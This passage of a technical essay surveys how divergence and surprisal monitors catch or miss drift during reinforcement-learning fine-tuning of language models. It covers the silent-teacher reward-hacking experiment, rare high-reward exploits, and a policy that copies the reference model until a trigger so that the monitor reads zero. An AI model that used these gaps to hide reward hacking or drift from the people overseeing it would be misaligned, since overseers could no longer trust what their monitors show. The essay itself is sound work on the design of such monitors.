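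If the extra code takes 30 bits, the limit is 21 nats for as long as the policy runs. More training data barely helps, because some easily described event always lies ahead, such as the clock reaching step $10^{100}$. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also note that a policy can copy the reference model until the event occurs, so a monitor would read zero until then.

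The theorem shows that a bad, low-divergence policy exists, but not that training will find it. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and language models do not predict text by weighing programs. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalizes very careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failures could appear in real systems as they get better at prediction. They tested part of the argument on a language model.

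### The silent teacher

In this experiment, the policy played a teacher, and the Mixtral-8x7B base model was both the student and the reference model. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the policy's total reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The policy network had a built-in divergence limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

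With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing in reply. The switch to silence used up divergence only once, as did a second change, from double to single spacing, which fitted more exchanges into the conversation. With 10 nats, the policy could not change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it still used almost the whole budget to move toward silence.

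Silence added little to the divergence from Mixtral because, after several empty turns, Mixtral gave another empty turn a high probability. A human teacher would probably have said something eventually, especially to a student who had written "I didn't want to bother you." Cohen and colleagues point out that 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even that fraction of real training conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores such remarks. They infer that the policy was more than 10 nats from human conversation while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is plausible, but they could not measure the divergence from human conversation.

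They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat policy | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| Original model against 20-nat policy | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

The evidence comes from one task with a crude reward. There were three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because its policy earned much less reward. The theorem also relies on near-optimal policies having short descriptions, which the experiment did not test. Staying silent is a simple policy, but not because it maximizes this reward.

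The silent teacher's 20 nats is arguably not a low reading, and a strict limit on total KL would have caught it. But such a limit would also flag healthy runs. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, Llama moved 70.6 nats during GRPO training on an arithmetic puzzle without getting worse at other tasks.

### A more cautious reference model

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with an imitator that underestimates probabilities when it is uncertain. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes how such an imitator works. At each step, it keeps the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. Its probabilities can therefore add up to less than one, and it asks the demonstrator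 to choose with the remaining probability.

If the true demonstrator is among the models kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The policy's log-ratio against the imitator is therefore at least as large as its log-ratio against the demonstrator, which gives:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{imitator})\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})$$

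A low reading against such a reference would guarantee a low divergence from the demonstrator. The imitator also needs less help over time. In a simulation with about half a million possible demonstrators, it chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left.

Nobody has a practical version of the imitator for language models. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

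In a LessWrong discussion of the proposal by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that it stops working once people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. People can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues concede that their method could limit superhuman performance. Another suggestion in the discussion, still untested, was to apply the KL penalty to summaries of the text as well as to its tokens, because a conversation full of silence might look ordinary token by token but very strange in summary.

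### Confidence away from the data

Work on robots shows another way a reference policy can fail in unfamiliar situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) fitted neural networks to recordings of experts controlling simulated robots. Each network output a bell curve over possible actions. In situations the experts never visited, the curve narrowed almost to a single action, though it should have been wide because the network had no evidence about what to do there.

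At first, the reading is too high. If the policy and the reference are normal distributions with variance $\sigma^2$ and means a distance $d$ apart, the divergence is $d^2/2\sigma^2$. For $d=0.1$, reducing the variance from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the divergence from 0.5 to 5 nats. This penalty trains the policy to copy the reference's actions, even poor ones. The divergence then falls because the policy makes the same mistakes as the reference.

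Rudner and colleagues used a door-opening task to test how a reference policy's confidence affects training. Their reference policies had the same average actions, which succeeded about 80 percent of the time, but different uncertainty estimates. When the estimates came from standard neural-network methods, the trained policies reached success rates of at most 20 percent and then got worse. When the estimates came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, the success rate was nearly 100 percent.

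The formula does not apply to language models, which choose among separate tokens instead of points on a scale, but the same caution does. If the reference model has no good basis for its prediction at some prefix, the policy's agreement with it is weak evidence that the policy's next token is sensible.

### One-off costs in long averages

The silent teacher's 20 nats average less than 0.08 nats per token over the 256-token conversation, and many training logs would show only this average.

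Cohen and colleagues also extended the conversations to 512 tokens while keeping the total budgets the same, which halved the allowed divergence per token. Even with this tighter limit, empty replies stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget, because the policy could switch to empty replies early and keep producing them for the rest of a longer conversation.

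A fixed penalty per token did not solve the problem. In early attempts, the reward outweighed the penalty once the policy found a good enough strategy, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning at all. The researchers therefore built the budget into the network.

Averaging over prompts can hide even more drift. If a policy behaves strangely on one prompt in 1,000, and each of those responses adds 20 nats of divergence, the average divergence per response rises by only 0.02 nats. This could happen if a few training prompts had a faulty answer checker.

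Two runs with similar average divergence can also differ in how concentrated their changes are. *Sparse but Critical* compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained with a 20 percent clipping limit on increases in a token's probability and the other with a 28 percent limit. The 20 percent limit left more positions almost unchanged, but its largest shifts were bigger. Logging a high percentile of token-level divergence, such as the 99th, alongside the average would show this difference.

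Total KL can also mislead, because a long but harmless chain of thought can accumulate several times the silent teacher's total. Plotting the running sum of KL along the response helps separate the two cases. A small change at every token produces a steady slope, while a sudden switch produces a steep step. A new answer format can also produce a steep step.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

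A policy can also earn a very high average reward with almost no increase in KL divergence by very rarely giving an extremely rewarding response. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this is possible when the reward has a heavy tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$.

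Suppose the reference model's responses exceed any reward $t\ge 1$ with probability $1/t^2$. The average reward is then 2. One response in a trillion earns more than a million, perhaps because it contains a string that the reward model badly misjudges. Now let the policy produce such responses one time in 1,000 and otherwise behave like the reference model. Its divergence is:

$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}+0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-12}}\approx 0.020\ \text{nats}$$

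These responses alone add at least 1,000 to the average reward. In this example they add about 2,000, because rewards above a threshold average twice that threshold. The other 999 responses in every 1,000 are no better than before, so true quality has hardly changed.

Each successive policy in the table produces high-reward responses less often, but with higher rewards. In each case, these rare responses add at least 1,000 to the average reward. The last column shows the divergence when the reward has a light tail, where a response from the reference model has a reward above $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$.

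| Reward exceeded | How often the policy exceeds it | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 1 in 10 | 1.5 | about 1,000 |
| $10^6$ | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | about 1,000 |
| $10^9$ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | about 1,000 |

With a heavy-tailed reward, the policy's divergence from the reference model shrinks toward zero as the rewards become more extreme. If the policy's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $c/t$, the divergence is at most $c/t$ times the negative logarithm of the reference model's probability of exceeding $t$. That logarithm can be an arbitrarily small fraction of $t$, so this bound can be arbitrarily close to zero.

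Sampling makes these policies even harder to notice. A batch of 1,000 rollouts from the policy in the example has a 37 percent chance of containing none of the rare responses. The k1 estimate is then slightly negative, at −0.001 nats. A single rare response has a log-ratio of almost 21 nats but raises the batch average by only 0.02.

Kwa and colleagues checked whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, produced heavy-tailed rewards. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with the smaller model and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. Both sets of rewards roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. Results for the larger model on random tokens were ambiguous.

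In a search for token sequences with extreme rewards, the highest-scoring one received 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. That sequence was so improbable under Llama that using it one time in 100 would increase the divergence from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Such searches cannot cover all possible sequences, but these results are evidence against heavy tails in the reward models tested.

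A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic version. Many RLVR runs give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference model can then gain at most 0.1 in average reward. A developer can also clip a reward model's scores, but clipping can introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that clipped rewards would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to avoid very large losses.

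The theorem also does not show that training will find the bad policies. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to both grow during ordinary penalized training. They are more worried about runs that cap KL or adjust the penalty to reach a target KL, as Ziegler and colleagues sometimes did. When KL is fixed, a policy can keep raising its reward by making rare exploits more extreme, possibly giving up quality elsewhere.

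### Moderate errors in rare responses

Moderate reward errors can also produce large drift at a low divergence. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a low-cost judge that is right about typical responses and wrong about a few rare ones. Suppose 0.1 percent of the reference model's responses are bad, and the judge scores them 1 when they deserve −1 and correctly scores the rest 0. The judge's mean squared error on ordinary samples is only 0.004. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bad response by $e^{10}$, so about 96 percent of its responses are bad. Its divergence from the reference model is 6.4 nats, below Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10.

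More human labels on the reference model's ordinary responses would seldom reveal the judge's error, so Dandapanthula and colleagues start from the policy that training against the judge would produce. They give extra weight to that policy's rarer responses and ask experts to label a sample. Correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking in tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy, whereas using labels on the reference model's responses did not. The method assumes that the judge is fairly close to the true reward, which developers usually cannot verify.

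Other experiments also suggest that correcting the reward can work better than adjusting the KL penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge based on Qwen3-14B, with KL penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. After the reward model was trained further to score unfamiliar responses more conservatively, policies did better without the penalty.

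### Small changes to actions, large changes to situations

One program moves a marker up or down one place at each step, with equal probability. A second program moves its marker up 55 percent of the time and down otherwise. The divergence between the programs is only 0.005 nats per step, but after 1,000 steps the second marker is on average 100 places higher than the first. That gap is more than three times the standard deviation of the first marker's final position, which is 32 places.

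Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same effect in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The reward was meant to promote good health but put more weight on saving money on insulin. The trained policy gave slightly less insulin than the original at each step. The two policies' action probabilities were similar, but over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

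Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the situations that policies reach as well as the actions they take. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it is in state $s$ and takes action $a$:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\;a_t=a\}\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is one when the policy is in that state and takes that action at time $t$, and zero otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma < 1$ gives later steps less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the measure sum to one.

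Their theorem uses the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. Let $r$ be the correlation between the measured reward and the true reward on states and actions that the original policy visits. With both gains in standard deviations under the original policy, the theorem is:

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{measured gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})}\Big)$$

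With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, any measured gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees some true improvement. At a divergence of 100, the gain has to exceed 6 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can give such a guarantee in general.

A second network, called a discriminator, estimates the occupancy divergence by learning to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the original's. Its output approximates the log-ratio between the two occupancy measures. The table shows the median true reward from five runs, using the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher numbers are better.

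| Task | Original policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In glucose control, most of the improvement came from comparing occupancy instead of actions. KL on occupancy scored −48.9, nearly as good as chi-squared on occupancy, while chi-squared on actions scored −74.8. The choice of divergence mattered more in the grid world, where KL on occupancy scored only 6.86. In traffic control, however, a chi-squared penalty on state occupancy alone scored −2.18, worse than an ordinary KL penalty on actions.

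The evidence for language models is much weaker. In an RLHF test, chi-squared on responses gave a median true reward of 16.94 and KL gave 16.81, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues treat a whole response to a prompt as one action, after which the interaction ends, so occupancy makes no difference and they did not test it separately.

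For longer interactions, total KL already captures part of what occupancy measures add. In the marker example, the KL over the 1,000 steps adds up to 5 nats, which is also the divergence between the two distributions of final positions. If two policies act in the same environment, the divergence between their outcomes cannot exceed the total KL over all their actions. A low total therefore rules out a large change in the states reached, but a low average per step does not.

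Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter more as developers train language models to use tools and hold long conversations. A coding agent, for example, might become slightly more likely at each step to leave a failing test for later. After several hundred steps, it could be working in a codebase that the original model would rarely have produced. Comparing the codebases the two models produce would show this drift more directly than averaging the divergence over tokens, but it requires running the original model on the same tasks.

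### What a finite divergence guarantees

Despite these problems, a finite KL still keeps anything impossible under the reference model impossible. Language models rule nothing out completely, but a weaker version of the guarantee applies to them. If the reference model does something with probability $q$ and the policy does it with probability $p$, then:

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

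The inequality holds because grouping responses into two kinds can only lower a KL divergence. It limits how common any rare behavior can become:

| Total KL (nats) | Highest $p$ when $q=10^{-9}$ | Highest $p$ when $q=10^{-90}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 11% | 1% |
| 10 | 52% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 97% | 9.8% |

A policy with a divergence of 20 nats from the reference model can do something almost every time that the reference model would do once in a billion responses. If the reference model gives a string a probability of $10^{-90}$, the policy can produce that string in at most about a tenth of its responses. A limit on divergence is therefore useful only if the reference model gives the unwanted behavior an extremely low probability. In the experiment with the silent teacher, the reference model was Mixtral, and the probability it gave the unwanted behavior was not that low.

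A developer can find $q$ for a particular string by running the reference model over it once. But most unwanted behaviors can be expressed in too many different strings for anyone to add up their probabilities, and sampling a few thousand responses cannot distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

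## Signals from the text and from the prompts

A program that logs KL divergence already runs the reference model over each finished rollout. The log-probabilities from that pass also give the text's surprisal under the reference model, without using the policy's log-probabilities.

### Surprisal of rollouts

Researchers usually report surprisal per token, or as perplexity, which is its exponential:

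$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

An average of 0.5 nats per token is a perplexity of 1.65. Perfectly predictable text has a perplexity of 1.

Ordinary surprisal varies so much between topics that a monitor needs a baseline. The simplest is to sample answers from the reference model on the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, and score them too. The gap between the two averages is the excess surprisal from the earlier split of KL into surprisal and entropy. Sharpening can make this gap negative, since a policy that always picks the reference model's most likely continuation produces more predictable text than the reference model does when sampling. A gap near zero can therefore hide a few very strange rollouts among many sharpened ones, so it helps to log a high percentile of surprisal as well.

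Perplexity carries some information about how familiar a text is to a model. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this on OLMo, a family of models with public pretraining data, and found that a statement's perplexity closely tracked how often its word sequences occurred in those data. They then altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation and the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. For each altered set, they trained classifiers to separate true from false statements using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the unaltered version of the simplest dataset, the classifiers scored at least 0.96 on AUROC, the chance that a random true statement ranks above a random false one. Scores fell as perplexity rose, so perplexity predicted when the activations became less useful for telling true statements from false ones.

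Translating the statements into French or Spanish was the exception. It reduced the separation more than the other changes did but did not measurably increase perplexity, so an alarm based on surprisal would not have detected it.

### Why unfamiliar text can look likely

A worse problem, first found with images, is that a model can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to the kind of data it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored photographs of house numbers. The house numbers needed 2.39 bits per color value, against 3.46 for held-out CIFAR-10 photographs, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Images of a single flat color had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits. Averaging five separately trained models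 made almost no difference.

Their explanation is that the house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less, so they sit in the middle of the region the model covers. Reducing the contrast of the original photographs also raised their likelihood.

In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish the most probable inputs from the typical ones. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a surprisal of 10.5 nats. But an ordinary sequence has about 10 tails and a surprisal of around 32.5 nats, with a standard deviation of 6.6. A run of 100 heads is therefore atypical because its surprisal is too low. Their test flags inputs whose likelihoods are either unusually high or unusually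 low for the model's data.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler images generally get higher likelihoods, and proposed correcting the score with an estimate of each input's complexity. For text, compressed file size could serve as a rough estimate.

### Repetitive text

Repeated text is the language-model counterpart of a flat gray image, because models assign it high probability. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) fed models a sentence repeated 100 times and found that the average probability of its tokens rose almost steadily with each copy. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Even for sentences of random tokens, the probability rose from near zero to nearly 1 after enough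 repeats.

Repeated nonsense can have lower average surprisal than normal writing, which makes it look more familiar. Suppose a policy writes a 20-token string of nonsense and repeats it until the response is 500 tokens long. The first copy has a surprisal of 10 nats per token, or 200 in total. If the other 24 copies average 0.02 nats per token, they add about 10 nats. The whole response then has about 210 nats, compared with 250 for an ordinary response of the same length at 0.5 nats per token.

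This can happen in reinforcement learning. Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment in which models rewarded by a sentiment classifier learned to generate the same token over and over. The silent teacher's run of empty turns is similar.

The cause of the looping is still in dispute. One family of explanations attributes it to repetition in the training text, but *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that the causal experiments behind this explanation use only a few models and a single training recipe. Whatever the cause, a monitor can flag unusually low surprisal as well as unusually high, and count how many short word sequences in a response repeat earlier ones. Plotting surprisal by position also makes a loop easy to spot, because the curve drops almost to zero and stays there.

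### Tests of perplexity on language models

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarize BBC news articles, then gave it text from other sources. They again used AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, to measure how well the perplexity of its summaries separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Perplexity scored 0.91 on Reddit stories but 0.42 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which means it tended to make those articles look more familiar than BBC ones. One common failure was to summarize a CNN story as "All images are copyrighted". In English-to-French translation, perplexity scored between 0.34 and 0.66 across nine test sets. Distances between internal activations mostly did better.

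*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of this experiment. Perplexity again scored 0.42 on CNN and Daily Mail, and averaged 0.64 over four summarization sets. In translation it averaged 0.72, but individual results differed greatly from the earlier ones. On computer manuals and similar technical text, perplexity scored 0.91, where Ren and colleagues had found 0.34. Both groups used the same basic architecture and training data, but the earlier model was trained for 2 million steps and the later one for 100,000. Because perplexity can reverse direction between two such models, it needs to be tested on the actual model before anyone relies on it.

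Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the number of valid outputs. A sentence has only a few good translations, so high perplexity suggests that the input is out of distribution. In summarization, perplexity can be high even for in-distribution inputs, because an article has many good summaries. A chain of thought is probably closer to a summary, since most solutions can be explained in many ways.

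These results apply only indirectly to reference surprisal, because in both studies the model that wrote the text also scored it. A model usually gives its own output a reasonable probability even when it has misread the input. The equivalent in a training run would be the policy's perplexity on its own rollouts. Reference surprisal uses a second, frozen model that did not generate the text.

Monitoring a run is also easier than judging single texts. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.72 means that unfamiliar texts score about 0.8 standard deviations higher on average than familiar ones. That gap is too small to judge one text reliably, but an average over 500 rollouts would show the shift clearly. Averaging doesn't help when the AUROC is 0.42, because unfamiliar texts then score lower on average, and a larger sample only increases confidence in the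 wrong conclusion.

One proposed fix is to compare two models' likelihoods, which largely cancels out features that make a text easy for any model to predict. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, 2024) uses the likelihood ratio between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version to recognize inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. In a reinforcement-learning run, the same ratio on the policy's rollouts is the log-ratio inside the KL estimate. Using it would remove the advantage of repetitive text but bring back the sensitivity to sharpening that surprisal was meant to avoid. Comparing the reference model with an unrelated model of similar quality might avoid both problems, but this suggestion is untested.

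### Query-KL: the likelihood of the training prompts

A language model also assigns probabilities to the prompts, although nobody asks it to write them. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, track how these probabilities change during training. For a prompt $q$ with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the log-likelihood under parameters $\theta$ is

$$\ell_\theta(q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

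These likelihoods, taken over all possible prompts, form a distribution $\rho_\theta$, which describes the prompts the model would write on its own. Query-KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\theta\,\|\,\rho_{\theta_0})$, where $\theta_0$ are the parameters before reinforcement learning. Tracking it takes little extra computation, because the program computes the old likelihoods once and stores them, and gets the new ones from a pass that training already makes.

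Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 8,500 competition mathematics problems, with the usual KL penalty on responses. Query-KL rose steadily while the response KL stayed nearly flat. The training set was fixed, so the rise came from changes in how the model predicted the same prompts, although they describe it as drift in the training environment. The updates target only the probabilities of response tokens, but the same parameters also predict the prompt tokens, so those predictions shift as a side effect. Query-KL therefore measures output drift on fixed text and does not directly measure whether the rollouts have become unfamiliar.

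Their method, ERPO, modifies GRPO by replacing the penalty on response KL with one on Query-KL and by giving more weight to prompts to which the starting model assigned higher probability. Accuracy, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks and sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, was 0.143 before training, 0.274 after GRPO and 0.336 after ERPO. Further runs partly separate the effects of the two changes. The last column of the table below gives accuracy on MATH500, one of the six benchmarks, averaged over temperatures up to 1.0.

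| Training method | Query-KL | Response KL | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, penalty on responses | 0.968 | 0.060 | 68.8 |
| The same, with prompt weights | 0.593 | 0.011 | 76.1 |
| GRPO, penalty on prompts instead | 0.004 | 0.100 | 80.9 |
| ERPO, penalty on prompts and prompt weights | 0.083 | 0.073 | 78.7 |

The prompt penalty alone did best, so the weights are not needed for the gain. The weights also favor short prompts, because surprisal adds up over tokens. However, even the third row differs from the first in two ways, since it drops one penalty and adds another. A run with neither penalty would help separate these effects, but Zhou and colleagues report that their run failed to converge.

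The table also suggests that response KL stayed flat in the original run simply because GRPO was penalizing it. When the penalty was applied to the prompts instead, Query-KL almost vanished and response KL rose to the highest value in the table.

ERPO's accuracy gain over GRPO depends heavily on the settings. At the training temperature of 1.0, ERPO scored 75.2 percent on MATH500 and GRPO scored 73.8. With 16 responses per prompt instead of eight, the gap for temperatures up to 1.0 shrank from 9.9 points to 2.6. Halving ERPO's penalty coefficient to 0.005 lowered its score to 59.9 percent, well below that of plain GRPO.

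The same experiments give some support for using Query-KL as an alarm. GRPO's accuracy on test problems fell from 73.6 to 58.4 percent between steps 200 and 240, while its training accuracy fell by less than three points. ERPO, which had a much lower Query-KL, had no such drop in test accuracy. But this is a comparison between two training methods, so it does not show that a rise in Query-KL precedes a drop in test accuracy within one run.

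The estimate is also flawed, because query-KL by definition averages over prompts drawn from the current model, whereas the program evaluates a k3-style formula on prompts from a fixed dataset. k3 is unreliable on text from another source, and because it is never negative, it doesn't show whether the likelihood rose or fell. For a single prompt, a value of 0.97 could mean that the prompt has become six times more likely or three times less likely. Logging the plain difference $\ell_\theta(q)-\ell_{\theta_0}(q)$ would distinguish the two cases. Falling likelihood would suggest that the model is getting worse at modeling ordinary problem statements, while rising likelihood might only mean that it has adapted to the training set.

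### What "language drift" means in the theorems

Neither surprisal nor Query-KL shows whether anyone can still follow the policy's reasoning. Sullivan and Koller approach this question through a formal definition of language drift:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The distributions are over pairs of a chain of thought and an answer. The average is over what people would write, as in forward KL, so drift is large when the policy has stopped producing things that people produce, which is slightly different from writing things that people can't read. In the earlier eight-answer example, forward KL was tiny for the policy that sometimes wrote a bizarre string and infinite for the policy that always gave the same good answer.

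This matters for interpreting their theorem that RLVR permits unlimited drift. The proof mixes the starting policy with one that always writes the least human-like reasoning available, followed by the best answer. As the second policy's share grows, the reward never falls and the drift increases without limit. But the drift would also increase without limit if the second policy always wrote the most readable reasoning, so unlimited drift in this sense doesn't necessarily make the text illegible.

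Sullivan and Koller prove that drift during supervised fine-tuning is bounded as long as the model's fit to its training data never gets worse, because fitting the data forces the model to keep some probability on human text. The bound could still be very high, and they note that a particular supervised run may drift further than a reinforcement-learning run on the same task.

In their remaining theorem, Sullivan and Koller prove that whatever limit a developer puts on drift to keep the text readable, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. People sometimes answer wrongly, while the best possible policy never does, so perfect accuracy is infinitely far from the human distribution. They argue that this still counts as language drift, because if a policy answers correctly after reasoning that would lead a person to a wrong answer, its words must have changed meaning. But a policy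 could also reach the right answer by reasoning more carefully in plain English. They acknowledge that the theorem gives no figure for the reward lost, which might be negligible.

### Guessing the answer from partial reasoning

Since nobody can compute the human distribution, Sullivan and Koller tested legibility instead. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with five reinforcement-learning runs and five supervised fine-tuning runs per model. They then cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0 to 90 percent of its length, and had three other small models guess the final answer from each fragment without the original question. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

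The scores below compare the two training methods across all the cuts. A negative score means the readers guessed worse from the reinforcement-learning runs' reasoning. "Sibling runs" are copies of the same model trained by the same method with different random seeds.

| Base model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After supervised fine-tuning | Legibility to other models | Legibility to sibling runs |
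|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.32 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.63 | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the pattern to how new the task was to each model. Before training, the models tended to answer and then invent further questions, so the accuracy before training counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. By this measure, Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop, while Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve them. They argue that when training can't just sharpen existing behavior, the model learns new behavior, and its writing changes as well.

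That hypothesis is reasonable, but three models and one dataset can't do much to confirm it. Qwen differs from the other two models in size and pretraining as well as starting ability. Training the same model on an easy task and a hard one would be a fairer test. The difference in final accuracy doesn't explain the result, because comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy gave almost the same scores as before (−0.28, −0.18 and +0.01).

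The scores also don't measure how far any model moved from its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to copy worked solutions written for people, which may have made their reasoning unusually easy to follow. A developer using the test to monitor drift would compare each checkpoint with the starting model. Stronger reader models would also help, since models with at most about a billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong even when the text is clear.

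The examples show why this test can catch errors that surprisal misses. For a problem about a $100 grooming session, the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100", then reached the right answer, $70. In another solution, it expressed two fewer than 25 as "2 − 25 = 23". Both phrases are short and fluent, so most of their tokens would have ordinary probabilities, but their meaning is wrong and could easily mislead a reader who hasn't seen the question.

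The negative scores for Llama and Gemma's sibling runs suggest that separate runs learned different patterns. If so, a second model trained on the same task may not reliably interpret the first model's reasoning. Sullivan and Koller also checked that the models' answers depended on their own reasoning. Replacing a model's chain of thought with one of similar length from another problem made its original answer less likely, on average, in every run.

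### Language mixing

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an earlier and much larger case, in which the model's reasoning switched between English and Chinese. According to Sullivan and Koller, its developers found that penalizing language mixing made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. This result is consistent with the theorem about limiting drift, although a performance drop in one model is weak evidence for a general law.

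Surprisal is a poor way to detect this kind of change. A reference model trained on both languages can predict fluent Chinese about as well as fluent English, so most of the extra surprisal comes at the switch itself. If the first Chinese token has a probability of one in 10,000, it adds 9.2 nats once, which a per-token average over a long response would hide. The translation results from Haller and colleagues also suggest this.

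Counting characters is simpler and more reliable. A program can record the share of Chinese characters in each response and compare it with the share in the prompt, so that a problem posed in Chinese doesn't raise an alarm. Detecting a switch between English and French would need a language classifier, because the two share an alphabet.

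## Signals from internal activations

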